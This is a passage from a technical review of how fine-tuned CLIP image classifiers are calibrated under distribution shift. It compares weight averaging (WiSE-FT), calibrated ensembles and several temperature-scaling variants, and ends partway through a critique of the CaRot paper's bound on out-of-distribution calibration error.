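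Using the neural tangent kernel approximation, Tomihari and Sato showed that in the second stage of LP-FT, the change in features is proportional to the classifier's weights, while the resulting change in logits is proportional to their square. Doubling the weights therefore halves the change in features needed for a given change in logits. Large weights help to preserve pretrained features, which should protect accuracy, but they also produce large logits and overconfident predictions, which can damage calibration. Tomihari and Sato found that temperature scaling could correct the damage.

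Their experiments used language models on text classification, and the explanation may not transfer to CLIP. Their fine-tuning baseline started from a random classifier, whereas FT on CLIP starts from the text vectors and must also apply CLIP's scale of about 100 to reproduce the zero-shot probabilities. FT on CLIP therefore has large logits from the first step, while linear probing from a random classifier has to build them up. As a result, linear probing does not necessarily give CLIP a larger effective classifier than FT does.

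The calibration results are mixed, as one would expect if the classifier's norm explained only part of the miscalibration. LP-FT is more overconfident than FT on ResNet-50 and probably on ViT-L/14, as the explanation predicts, but less so on ViT-B/16. FLYP has no free classifier whose weights could grow, since its text vectors always have length 1, but it more than doubles the zero-shot OOD ECE on all three encoders. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues report the classifier's norm before and after linear probing, which would be the obvious way to test the explanation on CLIP.

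## Does averaging weights with the zero-shot model restore calibration?

Lipsum-FT keeps CLIP close to its zero-shot behaviour during training. WiSE-FT needs less compute and is applied after training, by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights. Applying it to FT, LP-FT and FLYP models lowers their average ECE on the shifted sets and raises accuracy, but their ECE stays well above that of zero-shot CLIP.

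### Interpolating between two sets of weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT to recover the accuracy that fine-tuning loses under shift. With $\theta_0$ for all the weights of the zero-shot model, including its classifier of text vectors, and $\theta_1$ for the weights after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

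The coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zero-shot CLIP) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The result is a single network of the original size, so classifying an image costs no more than before, and trying another $\alpha$ requires no retraining. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for anyone who knows nothing about the target images. For ViT-B/16 after standard fine-tuning, they report these accuracies in percent:

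| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

Every mixing coefficient tested from 0.5 to 0.8 gave higher accuracy than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, on ImageNet and on the OOD average. Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate also keeps the weights closer to zero-shot CLIP, but gave worse combinations of ImageNet and OOD accuracy. An exponential moving average of the weights that starts from the zero-shot model did about as well as WiSE-FT. Some later methods use this kind of average as a teacher during training.

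It is surprising that this works at all. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a classifier no better than chance. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the zero-shot weights and seems to stay in a region where error remains low along the straight line between the two models, a property called linear mode connectivity. If the logits $f(x, \theta)$ were exactly linear in the weights along that line, averaging weights would be the same as averaging logits:

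$$f(x, \theta_\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, f(x, \theta_0) + \alpha\, f(x, \theta_1)$$

This equation holds exactly if fine-tuning changes only the classifier. For full fine-tuning it is an approximation, but it is still useful because it lets us treat the averaged model's logits as an average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' logits.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found a substantial number of shifted images that both endpoints misclassify but the averaged model gets right. They illustrate this with a brown-furred dog standing on grass. One model relies on shape and background and outputs logits of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, because its training images showed cows on grass. The other relies on shape and fur and outputs 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because the camels in its training images were brown.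 Averaging the logits gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the prediction is "dog". Averaging works here because both models use shape, which remains reliable under the shift, and their errors favor different classes.

### ECE after averaging

In the appendix of the CaRot paper, Oh and colleagues apply WiSE-FT to three of the methods they compare, choosing for each the $\alpha$ with the lowest ECE on ImageNet. In the table below, arrows run from the fine-tuned model to the averaged one. The last column gives estimated mean confidence, again calculated as accuracy plus ECE.

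| Method | ImageNet ECE | OOD ECE | OOD accuracy (%) | Estimated OOD confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.0884 → 0.0714 | 0.2186 → 0.1209 | 57.50 → 62.36 | 0.794 → 0.745 |
| LP-FT | 0.0505 → 0.0510 | 0.1468 → 0.1395 | 59.92 → 61.63 | 0.746 → 0.756 |
| FLYP | 0.0635 → 0.0773 | 0.1836 → 0.1530 | 59.40 → 63.42 | 0.778 → 0.787 |
| Zero-shot | 0.0570 | 0.0736 | 58.39 | 0.658 |

Averaging removes two thirds of FT's excess OOD ECE over zero-shot CLIP, a little over a quarter of FLYP's and a tenth of LP-FT's. None of the averaged models is as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP on any of the five shifted sets, although averaged LP-FT comes close on ImageNet-R (ECE of 0.0561 against 0.0541). Lipsum-FT without averaging is better calibrated than all three averaged models, with an OOD ECE of 0.0914, but it is about a point less accurate than averaged FT.

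The estimated confidences may explain why the improvement is so uneven. FT's accuracy rises by 5 points and its confidence falls by 5 points, which narrows the gap between them from both sides. FLYP's accuracy rises by 4 points, but its ECE falls by only 3, so its confidence must have stayed about the same or risen slightly. The same is true of LP-FT. On this evidence, averaging improved the calibration of FLYP and LP-FT only by raising their accuracy, without lowering their confidence on unfamiliar images.

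### Why ImageNet is a poor guide to the coefficient

These ECE values depend on how Oh and colleagues chose $\alpha$, and a different choice might have lowered them. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaks at an $\alpha$ between 0.65 and 0.75 on ImageNet, at 0.40 on the OOD average and at 0.25 to 0.30 on ImageNet-A. Choosing 0.7 for its ImageNet accuracy would leave accuracy on the shifted sets 3 points below its peak.

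Calibration has the same problem, because overconfidence is larger on shifted images. Suppose that the gap between mean confidence and accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) rises linearly as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, from −0.04 to 0.08 on ImageNet and from 0.04 to 0.22 on shifted images. The ImageNet gap is zero at $\alpha = 1/3$, so a search on ImageNet would select this value. The gap on shifted images would then be 0.10, and any smaller $\alpha$ would reduce it.

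LP-FT may be an example of this. Its ECE on ImageNet was already low, so a search on ImageNet could gain little by moving far from the fine-tuned weights. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.1 for FT and 6.2 for FLYP, which also suggests an $\alpha$ close to 1. If so, LP-FT's calibration improved only slightly because the average included little of the zero-shot model, and including more might have helped more.

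The FLYP result is harder to explain. Although the search was for the lowest ImageNet ECE, averaging gives 0.0773, which is higher than both the fine-tuned model's 0.0635 ($\alpha = 1$) and zero-shot CLIP's 0.0570 ($\alpha = 0$). A search that included either endpoint would have found a lower ECE, and even one that left out both should have come close with an $\alpha$ near either. Perhaps Oh and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced values, or tuned $\alpha$ on different images from those used for the reported ECE. Either way, 0.1530 is not the best OOD ECE that averaging could achieve for FLYP.

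A plot of ECE against $\alpha$ would answer much of this question. Wortsman and colleagues report accuracy at 21 values of $\alpha$ but no ECE, while Oh and colleagues report ECE at a single, unstated $\alpha$ for each method. The missing measurements would require no further training, since they need only the two existing sets of weights. They could show whether some intermediate model is both more accurate than zero-shot CLIP and as well calibrated.

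### When an overconfident model outvotes a calibrated one

When two models' logits are combined, the model with the larger logits has more influence, whether or not its predictions are more reliable. Suppose an image shows either a violin or a cello. A calibrated zero-shot model gives "violin" a probability of 0.80. The fine-tuned model would give "cello" 0.70 if it were calibrated, but training has multiplied its logits by 4. With two classes, the probability $p$ of a violin depends only on the violin logit minus the cello logit, which equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

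| Model | Logit difference (violin minus cello) | Probability of violin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned, if calibrated | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned, overconfident | −3.39 | 0.03 |
| Average of zero-shot and calibrated | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Average of zero-shot and overconfident | −1.00 | 0.27 |

If the two classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true class, the correct odds of a violin are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) = 1.71, or a probability of 0.63. The average with the calibrated model picks "violin" but is slightly underconfident. The average with the overconfident model is less accurate and worse calibrated, because it picks "cello" with a confidence of 0.73 when only 37% of such images show a cello. Lowering $\alpha$ below 0.29 would compensate enough for the average to pick "violin" again.

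Lin and colleagues argue that WiSE-FT has this problem and prove a version of the claim in a simplified setting with two equally good models. Each model uses two features that always indicate the class and three that do so reliably only in the training data. Under shift, each unreliable feature has a probability $p$ of taking the value typical of a randomly drawn class. If one model's logits are more than five times too large, the averaged model's accuracy is lower than if both models' logits had the same scale. The difference is at least $34p^3/729$, or 3.4 percentage points at $p = 0.9$.

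Whether real fine-tuned models dominate the vote in this way depends on how they are fine-tuned. Wortsman and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when they trained only the classifier. They measured confidence as the difference between the two largest logits. This difference was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet but larger for the zero-shot model under shift, so each model carried more weight where it was better. With full fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues found a mean confidence above 0.7 on ImageNet-A at an accuracy of 0.37, so a fully fine-tuned model can outvote zero-shot CLIP on the images where its own predictions are least reliable.

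Their remedy, BANG (balanced averaging), makes the fine-tuned model less confident before the averaging, by training it with label smoothing, mixup or both. The OOD average accuracies for ViT-B/16 are:

| Training | Fine-tuned model (%) | After averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6 | 64.9 |

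BANG improves accuracy, but lower confidence may not be the reason. Mixup also makes the fine-tuned model 3 points more accurate before averaging, which could explain the gain afterward. Label smoothing offers a cleaner comparison because its weakest setting slightly lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy, to 53.6%, yet the averaged model still improved to 63.6%. This fits the argument that lower confidence helps, but the gain is small. Random colour changes to the training images brought the averaged model to 63.4% without reducing overconfidence.

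Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by shrinking the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights before averaging, which raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%. But their formula for this experiment is the WiSE-FT formula with an $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5, chosen separately for each shifted set. Choosing $\alpha$ the same way from Wortsman and colleagues' published accuracies gives 63.9%, so tuning $\alpha$ on the test sets accounts for most of the gain. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the influence of an overconfident fine-tuned model, as in the violin example, but it would also help if that model were simply less accurate on the shifted images.

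All these comparisons concern accuracy. Training with label smoothing or mixup reduced the fine-tuned model's overconfidence on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so the averaged model should be less confident too. However, we can't infer from this how close its ECE would be to zero-shot CLIP's.

### Averaging predictions instead of weights

The alternative is to run both models on every image and combine their outputs, at twice the computing cost. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, did this with pairs of models, one from standard training and one from a method meant to improve robustness. All four had also worked on LP-FT. Their procedure has two steps:

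1. For each model, divide the logits by a number that makes its mean confidence equal its accuracy on held-out in-distribution data.
2. Average the two models' probabilities.

Over eleven distribution shifts, the combination averaged 90.3% accuracy in distribution and 74.5% out of distribution, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the standard models and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust models. The first step is meant to prevent the outvoting described above. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the logits of two calibrated models is the most accurate way to combine them if the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true class.

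The proof covers only the distribution on which the models are calibrated. Kumar and colleagues note that both models usually remain very miscalibrated out of distribution, even after the first step. This does little harm to accuracy if both are equally overconfident, but zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP are not. The first step also does not carry over to weight averaging, because it changes only the final logits, not the scale of the earlier layers. When Lin and colleagues rescaled only the fine-tuned classifier before averaging weights, accuracy stayed at 63.0%.

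Averaging probabilities does have one advantage for calibration that averaging weights lacks. If the two models give class $k$ the probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, then

$$\max_k \bigl[(1-\alpha)\,p_k + \alpha\, q_k\bigr] \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\max_k p_k + \alpha \max_k q_k$$

The combined confidence cannot exceed the weighted mean of the two models' confidences, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, which further reduces overconfidence. If both models were already well calibrated, the combination can be underconfident.

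Averaging logits, unlike averaging probabilities, can produce a prediction more confident than either model's. For example, one model might give violin, cello and viola probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, while the other gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but averaging the logits gives about 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, because each model assigns a low probability to the other's second choice. Weight averaging behaves approximately like logit averaging, so it can raise confidence in the same way. This may have happened with FLYP, whose estimated confidence on the shifted sets rose from 0.778 to 0.787 after weight averaging, even though zero-shot CLIP's was at most 0.658.

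*Model soups* (2022) makes a more direct comparison using soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models without the zero-shot model. With 20 models that differed only in their random seed, averaging the predictions improved calibration, but averaging the weights did not have the same effect. The models in a soup are all fine-tuned on the same task, so they should share much of their overconfidence, and the soup includes no better-calibrated model to reduce it. WiSE-FT includes the better-calibrated zero-shot model, which probably explains why it helps FT as much as it does.

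A fixed $\alpha$ gives the fine-tuned model the same weight on every image, including those where its predictions are better than the zero-shot model's. *DaWin* (2024), which shares several authors with CaRot, sets the coefficient separately for each image, giving more weight to the model whose prediction has lower entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is low when the probability is concentrated on a few classes. *DaWin* justifies this rule by a strong correlation between entropy, which can be computed without labels, and the loss on the true class.

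The drawback of this rule for calibration is that it gives more weight to the more confident model, whether or not its confidence is justified. In the violin example, the entropy is 0.50 for the zero-shot model and 0.14 for the overconfident fine-tuned one, so the rule would give more weight to the wrong model. If the fine-tuned model were calibrated, its entropy would be 0.61 and the zero-shot model would get more weight. *DaWin* also reports that interpolated models have lower entropy on average than either endpoint, and that choosing the coefficient per image lowers it further. This agrees with the logit example and with FLYP's estimated confidence, though not with FT's. Lower entropy generally means higher confidence, which improves calibration only if the model was underconfident or its accuracy rises by at least as much.

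## How much of the miscalibration does temperature scaling fix?

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, so it changes a model's confidence but not its predictions, whereas weight averaging changes both. On the shifted sets, temperature scaling removes 56% to 67% of the excess ECE that FT, LP-FT and FLYP have over zero-shot CLIP, although the LP-FT figure may be unreliable. It doesn't help Lipsum-FT or zero-shot CLIP on those sets. After standard scaling, every fine-tuned model is still worse calibrated under shift than zero-shot CLIP.

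### Fitting the temperature

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate a network after training. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $T$ for the temperature, the new probabilities are

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher values pull all the probabilities towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and values near 0 push the top probability towards 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so accuracy stays the same. CLIP's logits already include a learned scale of about 100, which *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) writes as a built-in temperature of 0.01. The fitted temperature divides these scaled logits, so $T = 1.25$ has the same effect as lowering the scale from 100 to 80.

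The usual procedure is to choose the $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$, the loss on an image of class $y$ is $-\beta z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(\beta z_j)$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\sum_j q_j z_j - z_y$$

The first term is the average logit, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and the second is the logit of the true class. At the best temperature the two are equal on average. When a model is overconfident, the first is larger on average, so the fit raises $T$. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so the best temperature is easy to find. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. On ImageNet, scaling lowered ECE from 0.055 to about 0.02 for a ResNet-152 and from 0.063 to about 0.02 for a DenseNet-161.

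Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling requires the validation and test images to come from the same distribution. To see what happens when they don't, suppose a model chooses between "violin" and "cello", and the winning logit exceeds the other by either 4 or 2. On ImageNet, the margin is 4 for 60% of images, and the model is right on 88% of these and 73% of the rest. On shifted images, the margin is 4 for only 40%, and the model is right on 73% of these and 62% of the rest.

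| Temperature | Confidence at margin 4 | Confidence at margin 2 | ImageNet ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

A temperature of 2 calibrates the model perfectly on ImageNet and halves its calibration error on the shifted images. The other half remains because the model is right less often at the same margin there, but temperature scaling uses only the logits and so assigns that margin the same confidence on both sets. A temperature of 4 would fix the shifted images but make the model underconfident on ImageNet. A temperature of 2 would have calibrated both sets if the shift had lowered accuracy only by making small margins more common, with accuracy still 88% and 73% at the two margins.

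### Results for fine-tuned CLIP

Oh and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each of their ViT-B/16 models, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet validation images rather than the one that gave the highest likelihood. The arrows run from the unscaled model to the scaled one.

| Test set | FT | LP-FT | FLYP | Lipsum-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.0884 → 0.0463 | 0.0505 → 0.0382 | 0.0635 → 0.0392 | 0.0384 → 0.0380 |
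| ImageNet-V2 | 0.1468 → 0.0786 | 0.0894 → 0.0509 | 0.1171 → 0.0633 | 0.0516 → 0.0599 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.1164 → 0.0484 | 0.0613 → 0.0477 | 0.0967 → 0.0532 | 0.0426 → 0.0419 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.3000 → 0.1798 | 0.2051 → 0.1450 | 0.2435 → 0.1792 | 0.1290 → 0.1445 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.2544 → 0.1408 | 0.1659 → 0.1028 | 0.2200 → 0.1370 | 0.1023 → 0.1165 |
| ObjectNet | 0.2753 → 0.1820 | 0.2124 → 0.1433 | 0.2383 → 0.1760 | 0.1315 → 0.1362 |
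| OOD average | 0.2186 → 0.1259 | 0.1468 → 0.0979 | 0.1836 → 0.1217 | 0.0914 → 0.0998 |

A single temperature corrects FT about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, where FT was only slightly more overconfident than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, FT was far more overconfident than on ImageNet, and an ECE of 0.14 to 0.18 remains after scaling. FT's mean confidence on ObjectNet can then be at most 0.71, down from an estimated 0.80, but its accuracy there is only 0.53.

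Scaling also shrinks the difference in OOD ECE between the best and worst of the four methods from 0.127 to 0.028, so they had differed mostly in their overall level of confidence, which a single temperature can adjust. For FT, scaling reduces OOD ECE about as much as averaging with the zero-shot weights does. For FLYP, scaling reduces it further, to 0.1217 compared with 0.1530 after averaging. But averaging also made both models 4 to 5 points more accurate under shift, which scaling cannot do. The two can be combined by averaging first and then scaling.

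Lipsum-FT is better left without temperature scaling. It was already about as well calibrated on ImageNet as any temperature could make it. The temperature search improved its ImageNet calibration by a negligible 0.0004, and the chosen temperature raised ECE by 0.0084 on the shifted sets. That temperature was probably slightly below 1, which makes the model more confident on every image, including those where it was already overconfident.

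Zero-shot CLIP behaves similarly, but an error in the CaRot paper obscures this. The paper's table of scaled results lists the same seven values for zero-shot CLIP as for FLYP, including an OOD average of 0.1217. If that row were correct, scaled LP-FT would be better calibrated under shift than scaled zero-shot CLIP. *General Response* gives more plausible values, in which scaling changes zero-shot CLIP's ECE from 0.0570 to 0.0561 on ImageNet and from 0.0736 to 0.0752 on the OOD average.

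LP-FT's unscaled OOD ECE is lower in the final paper than in *General Response*, but its scaled OOD ECE is the same in both. The final paper's LP-FT column may therefore report the unscaled ECE of a new model and the scaled ECE of an old one. If so, scaling halved the old model's OOD ECE, but its effect on the new model is unknown.

The benefit of temperature scaling on shifted images varies a lot between kinds of model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that temperature scaling lowered ECE on clean images but not under heavy cloud, where it changed the average ECE of models pretrained on satellite data from 0.400 to 0.403. Those models had frozen encoders, so the results don't show what would happen after full fine-tuning. The results for FT and FLYP are more encouraging, perhaps because these models are clearly overconfident on ImageNet as well as on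 shifted images, so a temperature fitted on ImageNet at least moves their confidence in the right direction.

### Fitting on perturbed images

If ordinary validation images give a temperature that is too low for shifted images, one could make the validation images harder. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, do this with random noise, which requires no images from the shifted distribution:

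1. Choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels, from the model's accuracy on clean validation images down to chance.
2. For each level, search for the amount of Gaussian pixel noise that lowers the model's accuracy to that level.
3. Pool the ten noisy copies of the validation set, with their original labels, and fit the temperature on all of them.

They tested this on seven ImageNet networks, using types of image corruption not included in the fitting. The perturbed version had a lower average ECE than standard temperature scaling on five of the seven. It made almost no difference for a ResNet-50 (0.050 against 0.049) and was clearly worse for a VGG19 (0.093 against 0.045). It did help the ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a natural shift. On clean ImageNet images, calibration was much worse than with standard scaling, and about as poor as with no scaling.

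Tomani and colleagues suspect that one parameter is too few to fit every level of shift. Isotonic regression, which replaces the temperature with a flexible increasing step function of the confidence, stayed calibrated on clean images when they fitted it on the same noisy set. Very noisy images probably get mostly low confidence, so this function can lower those confidences without changing the higher ones, though it can also change some predictions.

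*General Response* applies the noise method to CLIP, with these ECE values:

| Method | ImageNet: standard scaling | ImageNet: perturbed | OOD average: standard scaling | OOD average: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0561 | 0.1873 | 0.0752 | 0.1444 |
| FT | 0.0463 | 0.0965 | 0.1259 | 0.0822 |
| LP-FT | 0.0382 | 0.1434 | 0.0979 | 0.1060 |
| FLYP | 0.0392 | 0.0539 | 0.1217 | 0.0866 |

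When the temperature is fitted on perturbed validation images, both FT and FLYP come close to zero-shot CLIP's average OOD ECE of 0.0736. However, this scaling raises FT's ImageNet ECE to 0.0965. FLYP improves on both measures, with its ECE falling from 0.0635 to 0.0539 on ImageNet and from 0.1836 to 0.0866 on the OOD average.

Under shift, the method makes calibration slightly worse for LP-FT and much worse for zero-shot CLIP. It probably overcorrects them, because its noisy images are harder than the real shifted ones. Ten accuracy levels spaced evenly from FT's 81.5% down to chance average about 41%, which is lower than FT's accuracy on any of the five sets. The same calculation gives 34% for zero-shot CLIP, whose accuracy under shift averages 58%. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely a model's overconfidence on noisy images matches its overconfidence on real shifted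 ones, which nobody can check without labelled shifted images.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also finds that a temperature fitted on ordinary validation images often fails under shift. It instead uses unlabelled test images, fitting the temperature of CLIP or a similar model so that its predictions resemble those of a second model trained on the task. But the paper describes that second model as typically somewhat overconfident under shift, so copying its confidence would copy this error.

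### Combining scaling with mixup

Training with mixup made FT and LP-FT less overconfident but also less accurate under shift. *General Response* also tests the two methods with temperature scaling and adds a variant, Mixup Inference in Training (MIT), from a paper on mixup's pitfalls for calibration. The last three columns show ECE on the OOD average. The unscaled FT value comes from the CaRot paper because *General Response* mistakenly repeats the scaled value in its place.

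| Training | OOD accuracy (%) | Unscaled | Standard scaling | Perturbed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 57.50 | 0.2186 | 0.1259 | 0.0822 |
| FT with mixup | 54.00 | 0.1806 | 0.1452 | 0.1085 |
| FT with MIT | 52.41 | 0.2130 | 0.1084 | 0.1043 |
| LP-FT | 58.22 | 0.1935 | 0.0979 | 0.1060 |
| LP-FT with mixup | 55.66 | 0.1426 | 0.1221 | 0.0906 |
| LP-FT with MIT | 53.17 | 0.2176 | 0.1073 | 0.0979 |

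Mixup improves calibration before temperature scaling, but after standard scaling, models trained with mixup are worse calibrated than those trained without it. Mixup and a higher temperature both reduce overall confidence, so scaling has less left to correct in models trained with mixup. One possible reason they end up worse is that mixup widens FT's accuracy gap between ImageNet and the shifted sets from 24 to 28.5 points, so a temperature that suits ImageNet suits the shifted sets less well. This can't be the whole explanation, because MIT widens the gap to 29 points and still has a lower ECE than plain FT after standard scaling.

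With FT, MIT lowers OOD accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by 0.0175, and with LP-FT it raises ECE. Fitting the temperature of plain FT on noisy images reduces ECE by more without lowering accuracy, so neither form of mixup looks worthwhile here.

### A long-tailed validation set

One reviewer of the CaRot paper argued that temperature scaling was more practical because it already made OOD ECE low with almost no overhead. Oh and colleagues replied with their experiment on the reduced ImageNet, in which some classes have many more training images than others. They gave the validation set the same class imbalance but left all the test sets unchanged. The arrows again run from unscaled to scaled.

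| Method | ImageNet ECE | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.1369 → 0.0652 | 0.2266 → 0.1214 |
| LP-FT | 0.0985 → 0.0602 | 0.1787 → 0.1131 |
| FLYP | 0.0444 → 0.0419 | 0.0929 → 0.1044 |

Temperature scaling worsens the calibration of FLYP and CaRot on the shifted sets, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the difference between the validation and test distributions. If common classes dominate the validation set, the fitted temperature could well be too low for rare classes and unfamiliar images, because the model has seen many examples of the common classes and is probably more accurate on them.

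However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. It changes the training images along with the validation images, and it includes no run that scales the same FLYP model on a balanced validation set. FT and LP-FT still benefit a great deal from scaling on their long-tailed validation set. Lipsum-FT's calibration under shift also became worse after scaling, without any class imbalance. FLYP and Lipsum-FT both had a low ECE on ImageNet before scaling, which left little overconfidence to correct there.

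The result shows that for temperature scaling to work, the model must be right as often on the validation images as on the images it will be used on, at any given set of logits. Differences between the two sets of images in class proportions, style or viewpoint can break this condition. Testing on ImageNet would not have revealed the problem with FLYP, because scaling slightly improved its ECE there.

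### Adding unrelated images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, made a much broader comparison. They trained 420 models on eight datasets, some from scratch and others from the image encoders of the foundation models CLIP, SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP), DINOv2 and MAE (both pretrained on images alone) and, for medical images, BioMedCLIP. They combined each of five training losses with each of ten corrections applied after training, and measured ECE and the Brier score on each dataset's own test images and on shifted ones.

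Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever correction was used, and temperature scaling still helped them. The most useful change to scaling was to include images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the labelled validation images, about one for every ten, gave each texture a target probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, and fit the temperature on the combined set. For the fine-tuned models, this method had the best calibration, averaged over ordinary and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets.

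It may seem odd that pictures of textures can improve confidence on mammograms, but the loss explains it. For a texture image, the derivative with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\sum_j q_j z_j - \frac{1}{K} \sum_j z_j$$

The first sum gives more weight to the larger logits, so the derivative is positive unless all the logits are equal. Every texture image therefore pushes $\beta$ down, which raises the temperature. Adding textures always makes the model less confident than fitting on the validation images alone, and the number of textures determines how much less. This should improve calibration whenever the model is overconfident on shifted images, whatever they depict, but it should harm calibration on ordinary images if the model was already well calibrated on them.

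Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where the corrections with the lowest ECE under shift had a noticeably higher ECE on ordinary test images. They chose the 10% share after comparing different amounts on the shifted test sets themselves, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

Setting a separate temperature for each image could in principle avoid the trade-off by lowering confidence only on unfamiliar images. Energy-based scaling adjusts the temperature using $-\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which tends to differ between correct predictions and wrong or unrelated ones. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling once both used textures. Another method, which uses the distance between an image's features and those of known images, had mixed effects. These results are evidence against the single temperature being the main limitation,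 at least with the signals these methods use to recognize unfamiliar images.

Changing the training loss can also reduce overconfidence. Before correction, the fine-tuned models trained with label smoothing plus a penalty on low-entropy predictions were the best calibrated under shift on six of the eight datasets, but their calibration without shift was often worse. After correction, no loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. Mixup on CLIP gave a similar result.

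The advice to add textures applies to single models, not ensembles. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models, adding textures often made calibration worse on both ordinary and shifted images. Averaging probabilities already lowers confidence, and adding textures probably lowers it too much. Calibration under shift was best when they scaled each model separately on ordinary validation images before averaging, the same order Kumar, Ma and colleagues used for their calibrated ensembles.

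The datasets are only partly comparable to ImageNet and its shifted sets. Four contain medical images, and none has more than 345 classes. DomainNet comes closest, with photographs for training and sketches, paintings and clip art for testing. The study averages its fine-tuning results over several encoders, only one of which is CLIP. It uses no text encoder, so it has no counterpart to FLYP, and it gives no zero-shot reference. The texture effect should have the same direction for fine-tuned CLIP, because the direction follows from the loss, but its size may differ, since the best share of textures varied between datasets. FT and FLYP are the most likely to benefit because they remain substantially overconfident after standard scaling. Zero-shot CLIP's calibration could easily get worse, as it did with the noisy images.

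## What does the bound on out-of-distribution calibration error say, and does its proof hold?

A temperature fitted on ImageNet corrects overconfidence on ImageNet, but not the additional overconfidence on sketches or unusual photographs. In Theorem 3.1 of the CaRot paper, Oh and colleagues present a guarantee that would fill this gap using only ImageNet data. The theorem bounds calibration error under shift using calibration error in distribution and a measure of how redundant the image features are.

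The inequality is trivially true because its left side never exceeds 1 and its right side is at least the number of features. It therefore holds for every model, however badly calibrated. The published proof also contains a false step. Part of the idea behind the bound still works as a heuristic, and a different inequality can replace the published one.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns binary classification with labels 0 and 1. A predictor $h$ takes an image's feature vector $x$, which has $d$ entries $x[1], \dots, x[d]$, and outputs a probability that the label is 1. Its error $\varepsilon(h)$ is its mean squared distance from an ideal calibrated predictor. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $N$ training examples, the theorem asserts that

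$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h) \;\le\; \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma}_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + d_h \log\frac{N}{d_h}\Bigr)}\right)$$

The right side has four terms:

- $\hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(h)$ is the predictor's error on the in-distribution examples.
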